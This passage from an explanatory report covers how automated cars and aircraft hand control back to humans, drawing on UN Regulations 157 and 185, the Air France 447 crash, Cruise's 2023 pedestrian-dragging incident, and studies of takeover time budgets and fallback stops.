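The car therefore travels about 524 metres in 19 seconds. It has room to do this before a motorway exit marked on its map, but not before a fallen ladder that its sensors first detect 200 metres ahead, five and a half seconds away. The ten seconds are meant for problems that can wait that long. The regulation requires the car to deal with an imminent collision itself, by braking hard or steering, and lets it start the minimal-risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure.

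### Level 3 cars and the new UN rules in late 2026

Carmakers have sold few Level 3 cars. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds to resume control, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). Its Level 3 system won approval in Germany for speeds up to 95 km/h, but in January 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the company was leaving it out of the revised S-Class. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, one for up to 50 km/h and the other for up to 80 km/h.

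On 24 June 2026 the UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that need no standby driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. One of the two new instruments, UN Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 157 took effect about seven months after its adoption. With a similar delay, the new regulation would take effect around January 2027.

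*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes the rules but describes them as a beginning, not a final validation of the technology. That seems right, because the UN forum adopted them before most countries had any experience of vehicles with these systems.

### Air France 447

An autopilot can hand back control far more abruptly than Regulation 157 allows a car to. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published in 2012, gives this sequence:

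1. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and the automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without their normal protection against stalling.
2. The pilot flying announced almost at once that he had the controls. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed.
3. The aircraft stalled, which means that its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it.
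4. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

Judged by response time, the usual measure, this was an excellent takeover, because the crew first responded in a second or two. They had more time than any driver in the experiments, but they didn't understand the situation, which got worse as they acted. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the aircraft was already stalling by the time the readings were correct again.

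The BEA considered the crew's startle when the autopilot disconnected a factor, along with confusing displays and a lack of training. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. In 13 earlier cases the BEA studied, crews of similar aircraft lost their airspeed readings in cruise but kept control. Crews can therefore survive an abrupt handback, but the outcome depends heavily on the skill of those on duty.

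Sellen and Horvitz describe a different way a handback can go wrong. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure. The pilot became disoriented, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet. As Bainbridge warned, automation can hide a growing fault, so disconnecting it later is not necessarily safer.

### When pulling over causes the injury

If people cannot be relied on to respond, the machine needs a safe way to stop. But an automatic pull-over can itself injure someone, as happened on 2 October 2023 with a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company. A law firm hired by Cruise reconstructed the event with the engineering consultancy Exponent in a report published in January 2024.

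A human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of the taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. The taxi drove on for about 6 metres, at up to roughly 7 mph, dragging her and causing further serious injuries.

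The manoeuvre would have been reasonable after a minor side collision, which is how the software had classified the impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash, and California suspended the company's permits for driverless operation.

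Staying put after a collision is a better default, but it isn't always safe either. A car that stops in a fast motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. The car should move only if staying put is clearly dangerous and it has good evidence that the space around and underneath it is clear.

### Earlier and staged requests

The obvious remedy is to ask drivers to take over sooner. In a simulator study summarised by iMotions, a research-software company, few drivers who were watching a video could handle a hazard safely with two seconds to respond, but most could with five or eight.

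The benefit of extra seconds is less certain. Liang and colleagues had 57 drivers take over nine times each at 100 km/h, always with a seven-second budget. Nobody crashed, and drivers who had five or six seconds left after their first input performed best, were more satisfied and felt less at risk. But since everyone had the same budget, the drivers with the most time left were those who had reacted fastest, and they may have been better drivers or had easier traffic. Researchers would have to vary the budget to find out what the extra time does.

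Most of the drivers wanted more than seven seconds. Their preferred budget, in seconds, was about

6.14 + 0.86 × takeover time

which comes to 8.5 seconds for someone who takes 2.72 seconds to respond. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive budget. The car would predict the driver's takeover time, then add 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is more. The idea is good, but this version has an odd flaw. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while a slightly slower one at 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. The formula matched drivers' stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13 per cent smaller, but nobody has driven with it.

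A request can also come too early. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and reports recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. A staged request reduces this problem by telling the driver first to get ready and later to act. In one experiment they cite, drivers preferred a gap of seven seconds between the two warnings. With a nine-second gap, drivers paid more attention to what they had been doing before.

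Drivers who are allowed to sleep need much longer to take back control. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car that raises the reclined seat, gives 30 seconds' notice and then stops. None of these schemes helps when the car detects a hazard late.

### Gradual transfer

A car could also hand over control gradually, for example by continuing to steer lightly while the driver gets used to the wheel. The case for this is strongest in the first seconds, when the driver is already acting but may not yet understand the scene. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) records steering and pedal movements from this period in a full-scale simulator and uses them to model how drivers behave.

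There is little direct evidence that gradual transfer prevents crashes. Shared control worked well in the simulated flying experiment described earlier, but the researchers had coached the participants. A car that resists the driver's steering could make things worse if the driver has seen something the car has not detected.

A simpler form of the same idea is to keep emergency braking active after the handover. Wang and Zhou suggest that the car should keep assessing the gap ahead while the driver's braking builds up, and that existing systems that strengthen a driver's braking could help. The driver stays in charge, and the car intervenes only if their braking is too weak. The road data show when such help might be useful, but not how many collisions it would prevent.

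### Preparing the person

Some of the best-supported measures are cheap. A takeover request should use sound or vibration as well as a visual signal, which saved 1.41 seconds on average, or 51 metres at 130 km/h. Letting people watch only a fixed screen, which the car can switch off, avoids the delay of putting down a phone (1.33 seconds, or 48 metres). A practice takeover could save another second, at least for a while. These savings come from different experiments and overlap, so a designer cannot add them up.

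Zhang and colleagues think training drivers is likely to achieve more than inventing new kinds of alert. In their meta-analysis, alerts that indicated where the danger was did not make people respond faster on average. Such alerts might still help people respond better, but the meta-analysis did not examine that.

Another approach is to involve the person before the machine reaches its limit. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, applies this to air traffic control. In its example, an automated system detects that two aircraft will pass too close to each other. The most efficient solution would take one of them near a neighbouring controller's airspace, which the system has no authority to arrange. The system prompts the human controller for that one decision, early enough for an answer, and continues managing the traffic, so the controller does not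 suddenly have to take over everything. The design is promising, but Nylin and colleagues developed it with a scripted scenario and did not measure its benefit.

### Designs that don't need a quick response

These measures make a good takeover more likely, but they do little for a driver who is asleep, ill or badly confused. The car must be able to reach a safe state alone in those cases. Suppose one driver in 74 misses a ten-second deadline, as in the more varied group above, and one automatic stop in 1,000 leads to a serious crash (an invented figure). Missed takeovers would then cause a serious crash about once in 74,000 requests, compared with once in 74 if every missed deadline led to a crash.

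The case for this approach is strong on roads, because a car can nearly always slow down. But the approach is expensive, because the car needs brakes, steering and sensors that keep working after a fault, and software that can distinguish a safe place to stop from a dangerous one. A manufacturer that has built all this has already done much of the work for a Level 4 car, which makes Level 3 less attractive as a product.

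An airliner cannot stop in flight, so its safe state must be steady flight. When the airspeed readings on Air France 447 failed, the aircraft was flying level with suitable power, and the standard drill was essentially to keep a known pitch and thrust. An autopilot that held both for half a minute, while displaying a warning that the airspeed was unreliable, would have given the crew time to work out what had failed before they needed to touch the controls.
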